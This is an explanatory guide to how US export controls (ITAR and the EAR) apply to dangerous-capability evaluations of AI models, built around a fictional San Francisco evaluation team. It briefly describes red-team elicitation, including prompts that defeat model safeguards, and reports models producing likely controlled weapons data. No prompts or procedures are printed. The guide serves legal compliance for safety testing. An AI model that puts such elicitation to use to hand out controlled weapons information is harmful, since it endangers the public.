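# Applying US Export Controls (ITAR and EAR) to Hazardous AI Evaluation Material

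## What ITAR and the EAR control, and why AI safety tests raise the question

Export controls are laws that restrict what may leave a country and who may receive it. US controls cover information as well as goods, and they also apply inside the country, so an engineer who explains a controlled process to a foreign colleague in the same California office may have made an export. Two sets of rules cover most items with a military use. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) govern military items, services and related information. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern civilian items that also have military or weapons uses, along with many ordinary goods.

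AI developers run into these rules when they test their own models. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could give real help to someone trying to build a chemical, biological, nuclear or other weapon. The need for such tests grew sharply in 2025. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, report that between June and August of that year OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed models whose biological expertise frequently exceeded that of human experts. To measure that expertise, testers have to ask about subjects that the control lists cover.

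### What a test leaves behind

An evaluation team usually combines subject specialists with red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. Drawing on Anthropic's description of its own practice, Bloomfield and colleagues list several kinds of test: short-answer questions about concepts, multi-step tasks that the model carries out as an agent, design tasks that use something harmless as a stand-in for something dangerous, and long conversations that test whether the model would make an attacker more skilful. Much of the work is elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or tuning to bring out the most a model can do.

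All this work produces evaluation material: questions and tasks, answer keys, prompts (including those that defeat the model's safeguards), transcripts of the model's output, scores, and reports that interpret them. These reveal very different amounts of information. A question may reveal little beyond what a specialist considers difficult, whereas an answer key contains answers that an expert has checked. Because the model generates the answers in a transcript, nobody knows before the test whether they will contain controlled information, and a fluent answer may be wrong. A score may be only a percentage, while a report can contain any of the other material, depending on how much the writer quotes.

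The legal question arises when the team shares this material. Many leading biosecurity specialists are foreign nationals, and developers also bring in outside evaluators and government partners such as the UK's AI Safety Institute. Bloomfield and colleagues estimate that a US export authorisation takes a month or more, while laboratories try to finish an evaluation in weeks. A laboratory can then delay its release, keep foreign specialists out of the test, or take the legal risk. Bloomfield and colleagues are arguing for an exemption, their examples are hypothetical, and they cite no evaluation that has led to a penalty. OpenAI also named export controls among the regulatory obstacles to safety testing in a submission to the White House on 27 October 2025, and asked for general authorisations in place of individual licences.

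### Two regimes, two agencies

The Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC), an office of the State Department, administers ITAR. Any item on the United States Munitions List is a "defense article" under ITAR. Besides familiar items such as aircraft and missiles, the list includes biological agents specifically designed or modified for military purposes.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the EAR. Its Commerce Control List gives each entry an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and the entries range from advanced chips to certain pathogens and toxins and the know-how for producing them. The EAR also cover unlisted items, which carry the label EAR99. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the EAR apply to all items in the United States and all US-origin items wherever they are, apart from stated exclusions.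 An answer key that contains technology and was written in California therefore stays subject to the EAR on a server in Bristol. Whether an item subject to the EAR needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

Items that ITAR exclusively controls fall outside the EAR, so it makes sense to check ITAR first. The first step in Stanford's *Export Controls Decision Tree* is to check whether the information is technical data on the Munitions List. Other agencies also have rules that can apply. The Energy Department controls technology related to producing special nuclear material, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission controls exports of reactor-related equipment, and the Treasury administers sanctions. A team that tests a model's nuclear knowledge may satisfy both ITAR and the EAR and still have to follow the Energy Department's rules.

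### How information becomes an export

*Technical data* is ITAR's term for controlled information. The eCFR, the government's online text of federal regulations, defines it in section 120.33 mainly as information required to design, develop, produce, operate, repair, test or modify a defense article. The term also covers classified information about defense articles and software directly related to them. It excludes general scientific principles commonly taught in schools and universities, information in the public domain, and general descriptions of a system.

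*Technology* is the EAR's counterpart, meaning information necessary for the development, production or use of an item. Information outside this definition is not subject to the EAR, so a sentence in a transcript is not controlled merely because it names a listed pathogen.

A *foreign person* is anyone who is not a US citizen, a US permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee. Foreign companies and governments also count. A Canadian on a work visa in San Francisco is a foreign person, but a Vietnamese citizen with a green card is not.

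The EAR uses *release* to mean the passing of information to someone. BIS recognises two forms: inspection that reveals the technology to a foreign person, and an oral or written exchange with one. Showing a screen on a video call or answering a question in a corridor can therefore be a release.

Under the EAR, an *export* is a shipment or transmission out of the United States, or a release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside it. The second kind is called a *deemed export* because the law treats it as an export to that person's country. ITAR also treats such releases as exports. Berkeley Lab, a federally funded research laboratory in California, tells its staff that disclosing technical data to a foreign national is an export whether it happens in the United States or abroad. The two regimes count a person's nationalities differently, as Boston College's *Key Definitions*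 explains. Email is the obvious route for such a release, but the University of Pittsburgh also warns its researchers about posting non-public data on an intranet, where most evaluation teams keep their transcripts.

Under the EAR, some transfers are not exports. One is sending technology from one person in the United States to another who is not a foreign person. Another is sending or storing unclassified technology under end-to-end encryption that meets federal standards, provided nobody intentionally stores it in a country on a restricted list. However, BIS requires the same authorisation for passing on access information, such as a password, as for the technology itself if the person passing it on knows that an unauthorised release will follow.

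### Penalties, and liability without intent

The maximum civil fine under the EAR is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to BIS's *Penalties*. The State Department's *Department of State 2025 Civil Monetary Penalties Inflationary Adjustment* (2025) set the ITAR maximum at $1,271,078 per violation or twice the transaction value, whichever is greater. Both figures date from January 2025 and still apply. Agencies normally raise them every January, but the White House budget office cancelled the 2026 increase because a government shutdown had prevented publication of the October 2025 price index needed to calculate it, as Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* (2026) explains. The next adjustment is due by mid-January 2027.

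BIS can also bar a company from taking part in any transaction subject to the EAR, which could harm a firm that buys advanced chips more than the fine would.

In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay over $252 million for 56 unlawful re-exports of chipmaking equipment worth about $126 million. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) identifies this as the statutory maximum, which was twice the value of the equipment. At the fixed rate, 56 violations would have come to about $21 million. In August, according to Global Sanctions' *BAE Systems’ US subsidiary agrees $36 million ITAR settlement* (2026), the defence manufacturer agreed to pay $36 million over 104 charged breaches that it had disclosed voluntarily, including 38 unauthorised exports of technical data to China. That is roughly $346,000 a charge, a little over a quarter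 of the fixed maximum. Neither case involved AI testing. A transcript in a chat channel has no invoice price, so for an evaluation team the fixed sum and the number of violations would probably matter more than the doubled value.

Criminal penalties are the same under both regimes, up to $1 million and 20 years in prison per violation, and they require wilfulness. The wilfulness requirement for the EAR is in the statute (U.S. Code, *Penalties*), and the one for ITAR is in section 127.3 of the regulations (reproduced by CustomsMobile).

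Civil liability, by contrast, is strict, meaning that an agency can fine a company that did not know it was breaking the rules. The leading EAR decision is the D.C. Circuit's *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993). Iran Air had ordered three American-made signal generators through a German supplier and shipped them from Frankfurt to Tehran without the re-export licence that US rules required. The Commerce Department neither alleged nor proved that the airline knew it needed one. An administrative judge dismissed the charge more than once for that reason, but the department overruled him and imposed the maximum fine of $100,000. The court agreed with the department that a civil penalty requires no proof of knowledge, but sent the amount back for a reasoned decision.

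The precedent needs some care because the court was interpreting an earlier statute and deferred to the agency's reading under a doctrine that the Supreme Court overruled in 2024. But the present statute gives Iran Air's argument less support. The airline relied on a general clause about "knowing" violations at the head of the old penalty section, and the 2018 Act has no such clause. Its civil provision authorises a fine for each violation and mentions no state of mind. Some specific offences, such as dealing in an item with knowledge that a violation has occurred, do require knowledge or intent, but the basic prohibition on unlicensed exports does not.

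DDTC seems to enforce ITAR in much the same way. Williams Mullen's *Company Incurs $6 Million Penalty for Export of Controlled Software*, which discusses a settlement, notes that agencies can bring civil cases even when they believe the company didn't know the rules and broke them unintentionally. The 2018 Act does let Commerce weigh culpability and voluntary disclosure when it sets the amount of a penalty. So a laboratory that shares an answer key with the wrong colleague by honest mistake has probably still committed a violation, though its good faith affects the size of the fine and protects its staff from criminal prosecution.

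### The order of questions

Berkeley Lab's reviewers screen people and destinations first, then classify the information. An evaluation team does better to classify first, because colleagues may all be free to read the scores while some need a licence to read the answer key. The team has six questions to answer for each piece of material.

1. Is the information listed? The team checks the Munitions List, then the Commerce Control List.
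2. Does an exclusion take it out? Both regimes leave out publicly available information and the results of fundamental research, each on its own conditions. Bloomfield and colleagues caution that a company's confidential test results generally would not qualify.
3. Who will see it? The answer has to include contractors, people on the video call and anyone with the password to the folder, along with their nationalities and the countries they are in.
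4. Is the help itself regulated? ITAR controls "defense services", which include training a foreign person to design a defense article. The EAR forbid US persons anywhere in the world to provide a service that they know may assist a biological weapons programme. Neither rule depends on the team's having handed over a controlled document.
5. What permission does the team need? Sometimes none: the EAR require no licence for sending certain biological technology to members of the Australia Group, a club of 43 mostly Western allies that coordinate their chemical and biological controls. For technical data under ITAR the answer is nearly always an authorisation from DDTC.
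6. May the team publish it? Permission to show a report to one British contractor does not extend to posting it online, where the whole world can read it.

Answering one question rarely settles all the others. Even if material clears the first two, the fourth remains open. Unlisted items also remain subject to the EAR, which matters if a recipient is in an embargoed country.

### An invented team

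The worked examples below use one fictional evaluation. Ostrander Labs, a company in San Francisco, has trained a new model and wants to know whether it could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. The company has hired Calderbrook, a small firm in Bristol, England, to write some of the questions and grade the model's answers.

Four people work on the test at Ostrander. Joan Pruitt, who leads it, is a US citizen. Anh Tran, a chemist, is a Vietnamese citizen and a US permanent resident. Paulo Freitas, a Brazilian engineer on a work visa, builds the software that runs the model through its tasks. Mehdi Karimi, a microbiologist also on a work visa, was born in Iran and holds both Canadian and Iranian citizenship. Calderbrook's two graders are Gareth Bevan, who is British, and Carol Stein, an American who has lived in Bristol for years.

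They have 200 written questions with an answer key, a set of longer agent tasks, and a shared folder that fills with transcripts as the model works. Everyone joins a weekly video call where Pruitt shares her screen. Ostrander intends to release the model in six weeks and publish the scores and a few sample questions in the accompanying public document.

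## Checking evaluation material against the control lists

A team makes three checks, in order, to find out whether a piece of information is listed. It starts with the nuclear rules, because some nuclear information is secret by law and an export licence doesn't change that. It then checks the Munitions List before the Commerce Control List, because items under ITAR fall outside the EAR. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Order of Review*, this includes items described only by a catch-all paragraph of the Munitions List.

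The checks apply separately to each passage in a folder. ITAR treats listed technical data as a defense article, and under its order-of-review rules a defense article normally keeps its status when someone builds it into an unlisted item. By that logic, a controlled paragraph stays controlled inside an otherwise harmless report.

### Nuclear information

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data, a category Congress created in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It covers data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on making special nuclear material (plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium), and on using that material to produce energy. Data stay in the category until the government declassifies or removes them.

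Information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is secret from the moment someone produces it, which is why lawyers call it "born secret". Most other government secrets are secret because an official decided to classify them. The Atomic Energy Act does not limit Restricted Data to government work, and the Energy Department claims authority in its classification rules (10 CFR Part 1045) over data that private people generate without a government contract.

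The limits of that authority are unsettled. In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, although the writer said he had worked from unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar material, so no appeals court decided whether the law could apply to a private writer using such sources. The developer of an AI model that assembles an answer from public text is in roughly the same position as that writer.

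The Energy Department allows access to Restricted Data only for people with a security clearance and a need to know, so US citizenship alone does not entitle an evaluation team to see it. If testing a model on nuclear topics produces something that might be Restricted Data, the team should stop circulating it and ask the department's classification office how to submit it. Including the passage in an email to that office would spread it further.

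Unclassified nuclear know-how falls under a separate rule, 10 CFR Part 810, through which the Energy Department controls American assistance to foreign nuclear activities. Part 810 covers technology for reactors, enrichment, reprocessing and related steps in the fuel cycle, including know-how shared with a foreign national inside the United States. For many subjects, the department has given a standing authorisation for a list of countries that includes the United Kingdom. The Secretary of Energy must specifically approve transfers to other countries, as well as transfers involving the most sensitive subjects, such as uranium enrichment, wherever the recipient is.

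The other two lists also cover some nuclear-related material. The Munitions List covers simulations of nuclear explosions, and the Commerce Control List covers industrial parts with nuclear uses, including certain corrosion-resistant valves. Ostrander's test deals with chemical and biological weapons, so its material should pass the nuclear check unless a question strays into nuclear topics.

### What ITAR means by technical data

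The Munitions List has 21 categories. eCFR's *General Policies and Processes* says to start with an item's general characteristics, which point to a category, and then match its particular characteristics and functions to an entry. Categories usually list complete items first, then systems and parts, then technical data. The technical data paragraph depends on the entries above it, so information about an agent or missile can be technical data only if the category describes that agent or missile.

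An asterisk beside an entry marks Significant Military Equipment. Technical data directly related to manufacturing such equipment has the same designation. The entries for chemical and biological agents have asterisks.

Under section 120.33, information can be technical data if it is "required for" any one of the listed activities, such as designing, producing or repairing a defense article. Technical data can be instructions, drawings, photographs or plans. According to the eCFR, the term also includes information under an invention secrecy order, which the government uses to keep a patent application from being published.

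These rules depend mostly on two terms, "required" and "directly related," which section 120.33 does not define. "Required" applies to information, while "directly related" applies to software and appears again in each category's paragraph on technical data. In ordinary English, information is required for a task if a person needs it to do the task, and it is directly related to an article if it concerns that article and not just its general field.

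The leading case on the second expression is *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978), in which an American company had helped a French firm with a technique for wrapping composite materials that could be used in missile parts. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, read the law to cover only technical data significantly and directly related to specific articles on the Munitions List. If the information had both peaceful and military uses, the exporter also had to know or have reason to know that the recipient intended the military one. The court was interpreting an earlier version of the rules in a criminal case, partly to avoid a conflict with free speech, so a company facing a civil fine today cannot be sure of the same reading.

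In June 2015 the State Department proposed adopting Commerce's narrower definition of "required". Its 2016 rule, *International Traffic in Arms*, dealt with some of the 2015 proposals and left the remaining definitions to later rulemakings. As of August 2026, section 120.33 still used the word without defining it.

A cautious team should therefore read "required" broadly. If a reader could not make the listed article without a passage, the passage is probably required, even if it would be equally useful for making something unlisted. The exclusion for principles commonly taught in schools and universities removes much of the general science from control, and the exclusion for public information may remove more.

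### When a pathogen becomes a munition

Category XIV of the Munitions List covers chemical and biological agents. It treats the two differently.

For chemicals, the list mostly names what it controls: families of nerve, blister and incapacitating agents, and a short set of their precursors. A catch-all adds unnamed chemical warfare agents "adapted for use in war". The eCFR text defines adaptation as modifying, or even selecting, a chemical to make it more effective at causing casualties, degrading equipment or damaging crops or the environment, so the designer's aim matters. The category also excludes twelve substances by name, including chlorine and phosgene, which armies used in the First World War and industry now uses in bulk. Some cancer drugs contain a listed blister agent, but the finished medical products fall under the EAR.

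Whether a biological agent is on the list depends on what someone has done to the organism and what result to expect. An agent can qualify in two ways.

The first is genetic and applies to twelve named organisms or groups, including the causes of smallpox, plague and foot-and-mouth disease. One of these becomes a defense article when it has a genetic modification that does not occur in nature and that is known, or reasonably expected, to make it last longer in the open or better able to defeat detection, protective equipment, immunity or medical treatment.

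The second route is physical processing, and it applies to any agent listed in one of three Commerce Control List entries. The agent becomes a defense article when someone has processed it in one of several specified ways and the processing is known or reasonably expected to improve its persistence, its dispersal or its ability to defeat defences.

Which list a virus falls under depends on whether it has been modified and which organism it is, not on deadliness alone. A natural strain of a lethal virus stays on the Commerce list, while a modified strain can move to the Munitions List. If a scientist alters a listed virus so that it evades a vaccine, but the virus is not among the twelve, the genetic route does not apply. The virus then stays on the Commerce list unless the physical route applies.

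The biological entries apply regardless of why the work was done. A researcher who makes a resistant strain to develop a better vaccine may still have made a defense article. The entries are therefore broader than the common summary, which describes agents designed or modified for military purposes. OHSU's *Controlled Items*, a guide from Oregon Health & Science University, still gives a purpose test for pathogens, in language that matches the category before the State Department's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2016) revised it. A team that relies on a university summary could wrongly conclude that its defensive motives keep its material from being a defense article.

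The biological entries exclude agents shown to be so weakened that they cannot cause disease in the species they normally affect. They also exclude genetic sequences that cannot produce a working form of the agent. Test designers often use harmless organisms as stand-ins for dangerous ones, and the second exclusion may help when a task deals only with genetic fragments.

Paragraph (m) of the category controls technical data directly related to all these articles. Bloomfield and colleagues give an example on each side of the boundary: a protocol for synthesising a toxin may fall under the EAR, and a method for weaponising a bacterium may fall under ITAR.

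Several other entries in the category depend on who paid for the work, including those for certain vaccines, detection equipment, and modelling or simulation tools for designing or using chemical or biological weapons. The simulation entry covers only tools developed or produced under a Defense Department contract or other funding authorisation, so it excludes privately funded AI models, however capable they are. A laboratory that builds a testing tool with Defense Department money should read the entry closely, because the tool may be covered.

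### Nuclear effects, missiles and explosives

Category XVI is titled "Nuclear Weapons Related Articles", but it is now narrow, covering tools that model the environment created by a nuclear detonation, or that environment's effects on people, structures and equipment, along with the tools' parts and technical data. The Atomic Energy Act governs the design of the weapon itself. Unlike the simulation entry for chemical and biological weapons, this one has no funding condition. A test that asks a model to write detonation-effects software therefore needs a check against Category XVI, even though the evaluator may see it as a programming task.

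Missiles and explosives matter to fewer evaluations. Category IV covers rockets, missiles, bombs and mines, along with their warheads and many of their parts. Category V covers explosives, propellants and other energetic materials, and Category XII covers certain guidance and navigation systems. Items marked "MT" are also on the control list of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of countries that coordinate their missile exports. An older edition of *The United States Munitions List*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, excludes consumer model rockets made of light materials and without active controls.

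The State Department can also designate an article under Category XXI if no other category describes it, and the designation lasts until the department amends the list. A team cannot check its material against a designation that does not yet exist, but in a doubtful case it can ask DDTC for a ruling.

### What Commerce means by "required"

If the Munitions List does not describe the information, the team turns to the EAR. Not all *technology* is on the Commerce Control List. For most technology, the list applies a test from a provision called the General Technology Note. According to the University of Washington's *General Technology Note*, the list controls technology that is "required" for the development, production or use of a listed item.

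The Bureau of Industry and Security defines "required" technology as only the portion "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions". In its example, a product is controlled only if it runs at 400 megahertz or more. Manufacturing techniques A, B and C can make the product run at up to 399 megahertz, and adding D and E takes it past 400. Only D and E are required technology, even though the factory also needs A, B and C to build the controlled version. D and E remain required technology even if a manufacturer uses them in uncontrolled products.

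Suppose the same product, with the same threshold, were on the Munitions List. ITAR has no definition that limits "required" to the techniques that bring the product to the threshold. A manufacturer needs all five techniques to build the product, so in the ordinary sense of the word all five could be technical data, unless an exclusion applied.

ITAR and the EAR also differ on the product's operating manual. ITAR covers information required only for operation. Under the EAR, "use" means operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul *and* refurbishing, and Commerce has long required all six, so a manual that explains only how to run the machine is not usually "use" technology. But if a control list entry names individual elements, those elements are enough.

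"Peculiarly responsible" is harder to apply to a pathogen, because the entry has no performance threshold like 400 megahertz. Under the Bureau's note on the definition, the controlled characteristic of an entry with no number is what the entry describes. In the note's example, technology peculiar to making an aircraft for military use is required "regardless of significance". By analogy, a minor step that matters only for growing a listed organism could be required technology, while an important laboratory skill that applies to bacteria generally would not be. The Bureau has not published that analogy, and a protocol that combines many general steps into one specific procedure would be a hard case for it.

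The definition also sets part of the boundary between the EAR and ITAR. Unclassified technology that the Munitions List does not specifically enumerate falls under the EAR if it is required for an item subject to the EAR. But ITAR data about a defense article stays under ITAR even if a factory makes the article with EAR equipment. For example, instructions for making a munitions-grade agent in a commercial fermenter would remain under ITAR.

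### Pathogens, chemicals and equipment

The first digit of an Export Control Classification Number gives one of ten broad categories, and the letter gives the type of item: A for finished equipment, B for test and production equipment, C for materials, D for software and E for technology. In 1C351, for example, the 1 is the category that covers chemicals, microorganisms and toxins, and the C means the item is a material.

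An evaluation team usually has information rather than materials or equipment, so the E entries matter most. To find the right entry, the team first has to identify the item that the information concerns.

| Subject | Item entry | Main technology entries |
|---|---|---|
| Human and animal pathogens, and toxins | 1C351 | 1E001 (development, production); 1E351 (disposal) |
| Genetic elements and genetically modified organisms | 1C353 | 1E001; 1E351 |
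| Plant pathogens | 1C354 | 1E001; 1E351 |
| Precursor chemicals | 1C350 | 1E001; 1E350 (production facilities); 1E351 |
| Chemical production equipment | 2B350 | 2E001 (development); 2E002 (production); 2E301 (use) |
| Biological production and handling equipment | 2B352 | 2E001; 2E002; 2E301 |

University guides can mislead here too. OHSU's guide pairs the pathogen entries only with 1E351, so a team with a production protocol would end up at the entry for disposal. The guide also lists 1C352 and 1C360, older numbers that the current Munitions List does not use when it refers to Commerce's biological entries.

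Chemicals not adapted for war may fall under 1C355 or 1C395 as well as 1C350. The EAR define toxins as deliberately isolated preparations, so a natural toxin that contaminates food or a medical specimen does not count as one.

The equipment entries need to be read past their titles, because they use technical features, such as capacity or construction, to define which machines are controlled. Advice on running a common laboratory incubator is unlikely to be listed technology, but advice on designing the controlled feature of a listed fermenter probably is. The 400-megahertz reasoning works well for these entries because they set a threshold, as in the Bureau's example.

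### Intrusion software

The entries relevant to tests of a model's hacking ability are in a different part of the Commerce list. They came into force in March 2022, after years of dispute with security researchers who feared that broad controls would stop them from sharing information about security flaws across borders.

The EAR define intrusion software as software that is specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protective measures, and that extracts or changes data or makes a program run externally supplied instructions. The list controls systems and programs specially designed to generate, command or deliver this software, under 4A005 and 4D004, and technology for developing it, under part of 4E001, but not the software as such. A piece of malicious code may therefore be unlisted even when the toolkit that produces it and a detailed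 account of how to develop it are both listed.

The term "specially designed" narrows the tool entries. The Bureau illustrates it by comparing a garage door opener with equipment for setting off explosive charges. Both send a signal by electrical means, but the opener lacks the properties peculiarly responsible for the controlled function, so it is not specially designed. Software developed for general purposes can also qualify for a release, but documents from the time of development must support the claim. A general coding assistant probably has a stronger case than test software built solely to make a model produce and launch attacks. A team that records the purpose of its tools as it builds them will have evidence that a later memo could not supply.

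The carve-out for vulnerability disclosure applies to the intrusion-software provisions of the technology entry, but not to the tools. The Bureau defines vulnerability disclosure as identifying or reporting a flaw to people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analysing it with them, "for the purpose of resolving the vulnerability". A parallel carve-out covers responding to a cyber incident.

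Whether the carve-out applies therefore depends on both the recipient and the purpose. Suppose Ostrander extends its testing to hacking and its model finds a flaw in a widely used program. If Pruitt sends the details to the program's maintainers in Germany so they can fix the flaw, the carve-out should apply. If she sends the same details to Gareth Bevan in Bristol so he can grade the model, it probably does not, because Bevan is not responsible for fixing the flaw. A separate EAR licence exception covers some cybersecurity exports, but Ostrander would have to meet its conditions.

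### EAR99

Much of the technology in an evaluation folder may fit no entry on the Commerce Control List and so be classified as EAR99. For example, an unpublished company procedure for growing ordinary cells is technology because someone needs it to produce something, but it is not peculiar to a listed organism. An unpublished procedure peculiar to a listed pathogen would normally be classified under 1E001.

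A company can usually export an EAR99 item without a licence, though embargoes and restrictions on particular recipients still apply. An exporter who knows that a recipient will use an item in making chemical or biological weapons needs a licence even if the item is EAR99.

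## When published information falls outside the rules

A passage that matches a control list entry may still fall outside the rules if the information in it is already public. The EAR term for such information is "published", and the ITAR term is "public domain". The ITAR term does not have its copyright meaning, as the University of Mississippi tells its researchers, so a copyrighted article can be in the public domain for export purposes. Neither exclusion applies to Restricted Data, which the Atomic Energy Act governs separately.

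### The two tests

The EAR's test for published information is more generous than the ITAR's. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology is published when someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The section lists five channels after the words "such as", so other routes can also qualify.

ITAR's definition does not include those words. As reproduced on Lexaris, an online collection of legal texts, it requires that information be published and generally accessible to the public through one of eight channels, some of which (newsstands, second-class mail) predate the web. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2022) reorganised ITAR's definitions and moved this one from section 120.11 to 120.34, but guides such as the University of Nevada, Reno's *Publicly available, public domain, and open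 source* still give the old number.

| Point | EAR "published" (15 CFR 734.7) | ITAR "public domain" (22 CFR 120.34) |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the listed channels | Examples | Apparently a complete list |
| Books and journals | Yes, if anyone may buy or subscribe | Yes, on similar terms |
| Libraries open to the public | Yes | Yes |
| Patents | Not listed here, but a published patent should meet the general test | Yes, at any patent office |
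| Open conferences | Yes, in any country | Yes, but only in the United States |
| Open web page | Yes, expressly | Not listed; clearly enough only if the responsible US agency approved the release |
| Manuscript sent to a journal's editors | Yes, if the author intends publication | Not listed |
| Limits on further sharing | Defeat the exclusion | No general clause, but several channels require unrestricted access or unlimited distribution |

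ITAR also lists university research that is ordinarily published, which has conditions of its own.

The row on web pages matters most to an AI team, because models learn from the web and question writers search it. In June 2015 the State Department proposed adding public websites to ITAR's list of public domain channels, in wording close to Commerce's. Under the same proposal, information released without prior approval from DDTC or one of three other government bodies would not have counted as public domain, an exception that Export Law Blog's *That Was Then; This is Now* (2015) criticized. As of September 2026, section 120.34 contained neither the website channel nor the exception.

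Some readers think ITAR's current text already covers the web. The University of Washington's *Public Domain (ITAR)* lists websites with no access controls, although the regulation does not. Export Law Blog pointed out that ITAR accepts information available at public libraries, and that practically every library has internet terminals. The argument is reasonable, but in 2015 the State Department thought the web needed to be added to the text. A team that finds the same information in a journal, a library book or a patent doesn't have to rely on this argument.

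BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), a set of questions and answers, clarifies several smaller points about what counts as published under the EAR. A library that controls entry for physical security is still open to the public. A doctoral thesis held at a university but not readily available in its library is unpublished. An invitation-only conference can count as open if the organisers choose attendees for their technical competence, but not if they ban note-taking. Copyright does not count as a restriction on sharing.

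The current rule sets no price limit on subscriptions, as long as anyone who wants one may buy it. Older advice on price can mislead. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, which the 2016 answers replaced, treated a consultancy's $15,000 manuals as subject to the EAR because the price exceeded the cost of reproducing and distributing them.

Publishing material does not always free it from control, even under the EAR. Some encryption software stays subject to the regulations after publication, as do files posted online that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make a firearm. A laboratory that tests whether its model can write such files could not remove them from the regulations by posting them online. Sanctions are separate, and Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* warns that sending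 even public information to an embargoed country may require a licence.

### Principles taught in schools and universities

ITAR excludes general principles commonly taught in schools and universities, regardless of whether or how they were published. Instructions for one particular agent would not qualify, even if a professor taught them. The word "commonly" probably also rules out a technique taught only in one specialist seminar. A test question about why a class of compounds reacts with water is therefore much more likely to qualify than one asking for the conditions of a particular synthesis.

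The EAR have no matching clause. General science mostly falls outside them because the list controls only technology peculiar to a listed item. They also exclude teaching in a university's catalogue courses and the laboratories attached to those courses. According to BIS, a professor needs no licence to teach such a course to foreign students, even when the lectures include unpublished results from the professor's own laboratory. BIS says a company's proprietary course most likely remains subject to the EAR, so Ostrander probably could not use this exclusion to cover a training day for its graders.

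### Questions written from the open literature

Most of Ostrander's 200 questions come from published work, and their status depends on where each fact appeared.

Suppose Anh Tran takes a fact from a subscription journal. Anyone can subscribe, and public libraries carry the journal, so the fact passes both the ITAR and EAR tests. It still passes if she rewrites it as a question and stores it in a locked folder, because the public can still get the information from the journal. A fact from a company's blog passes the EAR test but needs another source to be safe under ITAR. The same is true of a fact from an open conference in Vienna, at least until the proceedings reach a library.

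Tran needs to apply ITAR's stricter test only to information that the Munitions List describes. Information about a natural strain of a pathogen on the Commerce list counts as published if it is on an open web page.

Suppose Carol Stein adds a detail she learned over years in the laboratory. If nobody has published it, it passes neither test, however well specialists know it. Such details are easy to miss because experts often cannot remember whether they read something or picked it up at work.

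Calderbrook also has to follow British law when it passes material on. The United Kingdom and 41 other countries coordinate their export controls under the Wassenaar Arrangement. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that the arrangement generally exempts information in the public domain, but Calderbrook still needs to check the British rules.

### When someone turns public facts into a procedure

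Suppose the answer to one of Ostrander's longer tasks is a procedure for producing a listed item. Tran found each step in a different journal article, chose among articles that disagreed, put the steps in order, and corrected a figure that Stein knew was wrong. The complete procedure is not in any library, although almost every fact in it is.

Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel argue in the Just Security article *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* that a model can produce new controlled information by joining scattered public facts into structured guidance or extrapolating beyond them. They are lawyers at the Law Reform Institute who co-wrote the biosecurity paper with Bloomfield. ITAR and the EAR both define controlled information by what it is needed for, regardless of whether a person or a machine produced it. If nobody has published the model's result, the exclusions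 for public information do not cover it. Bloomfield and colleagues add that these new combinations are what make the models dangerous enough to need testing.

The institute also tested models from four leading US developers on several Munitions List categories, working with an expert who had previously done classification work for DDTC. Every model produced information likely to count as technical data in at least one category. The testers asked straightforward questions and did not try to defeat any safeguards. They did not build anything to check the answers, and Khawam and Schnabel do not explain in the article how they ruled out a public source for each one. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models can produce detailed military information than that the information was not already public.

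The opposing argument is that a collection of public facts stays public. Both exclusions apply to information, whatever document it appears in, and each piece of Tran's answer was publicly available. The best official support is an answer in BIS's old Supplement No. 1. BIS noted that vendors of electronic databases charge for "retrieving and organizing information in a useful way", but said the information remained outside the EAR if it was also in a public library.

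A comparison with classification law also supports the view that arranging published facts does not create controlled information. Under Executive Order 13526, officials may classify a compilation of unclassified facts if it reveals a relationship that the separate facts do not. But neither section 734.7 nor section 120.34 mentions compilations. If arranging facts were enough to create controlled information, a scientist who emailed an unpublished literature review to a colleague abroad could be making an export.

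The database answer concerns a vendor that organises articles but does not decide which of two conflicting articles is right. In the same supplement, BIS told a professor who wanted to advise a foreign company on making very small electronic devices that he quite possibly needed a licence, because applying personal knowledge abroad exports that knowledge. Stein's correction is closer to the professor's advice than to the vendor's index.

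The text of the EAR seems to support a position between the two. Technology is published when "it" has been made available to the public, so a published step stays published inside a longer answer. An unpublished part, such as a correction, a choice between sources, or an order that a reader could not easily work out, can be controlled if it is peculiar to producing a listed item. A correction is the clearest case, because the right figure is a fact that no public source contains. Putting well-known steps in their obvious order adds little, if anything.

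ITAR's text is somewhat less favorable to the team. Its definition of technical data expressly includes "instructions", and elsewhere it defines manufacturing know-how to include the detailed processes needed to turn a design into a finished defense article. The State Department could plausibly argue that an assembled procedure is information of that kind, separate from the facts in it. It would still have to address the exclusion for public information, which ITAR does not limit to complete procedures.

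Khawam and Schnabel say that neither DDTC nor BIS has given authoritative guidance on model outputs.

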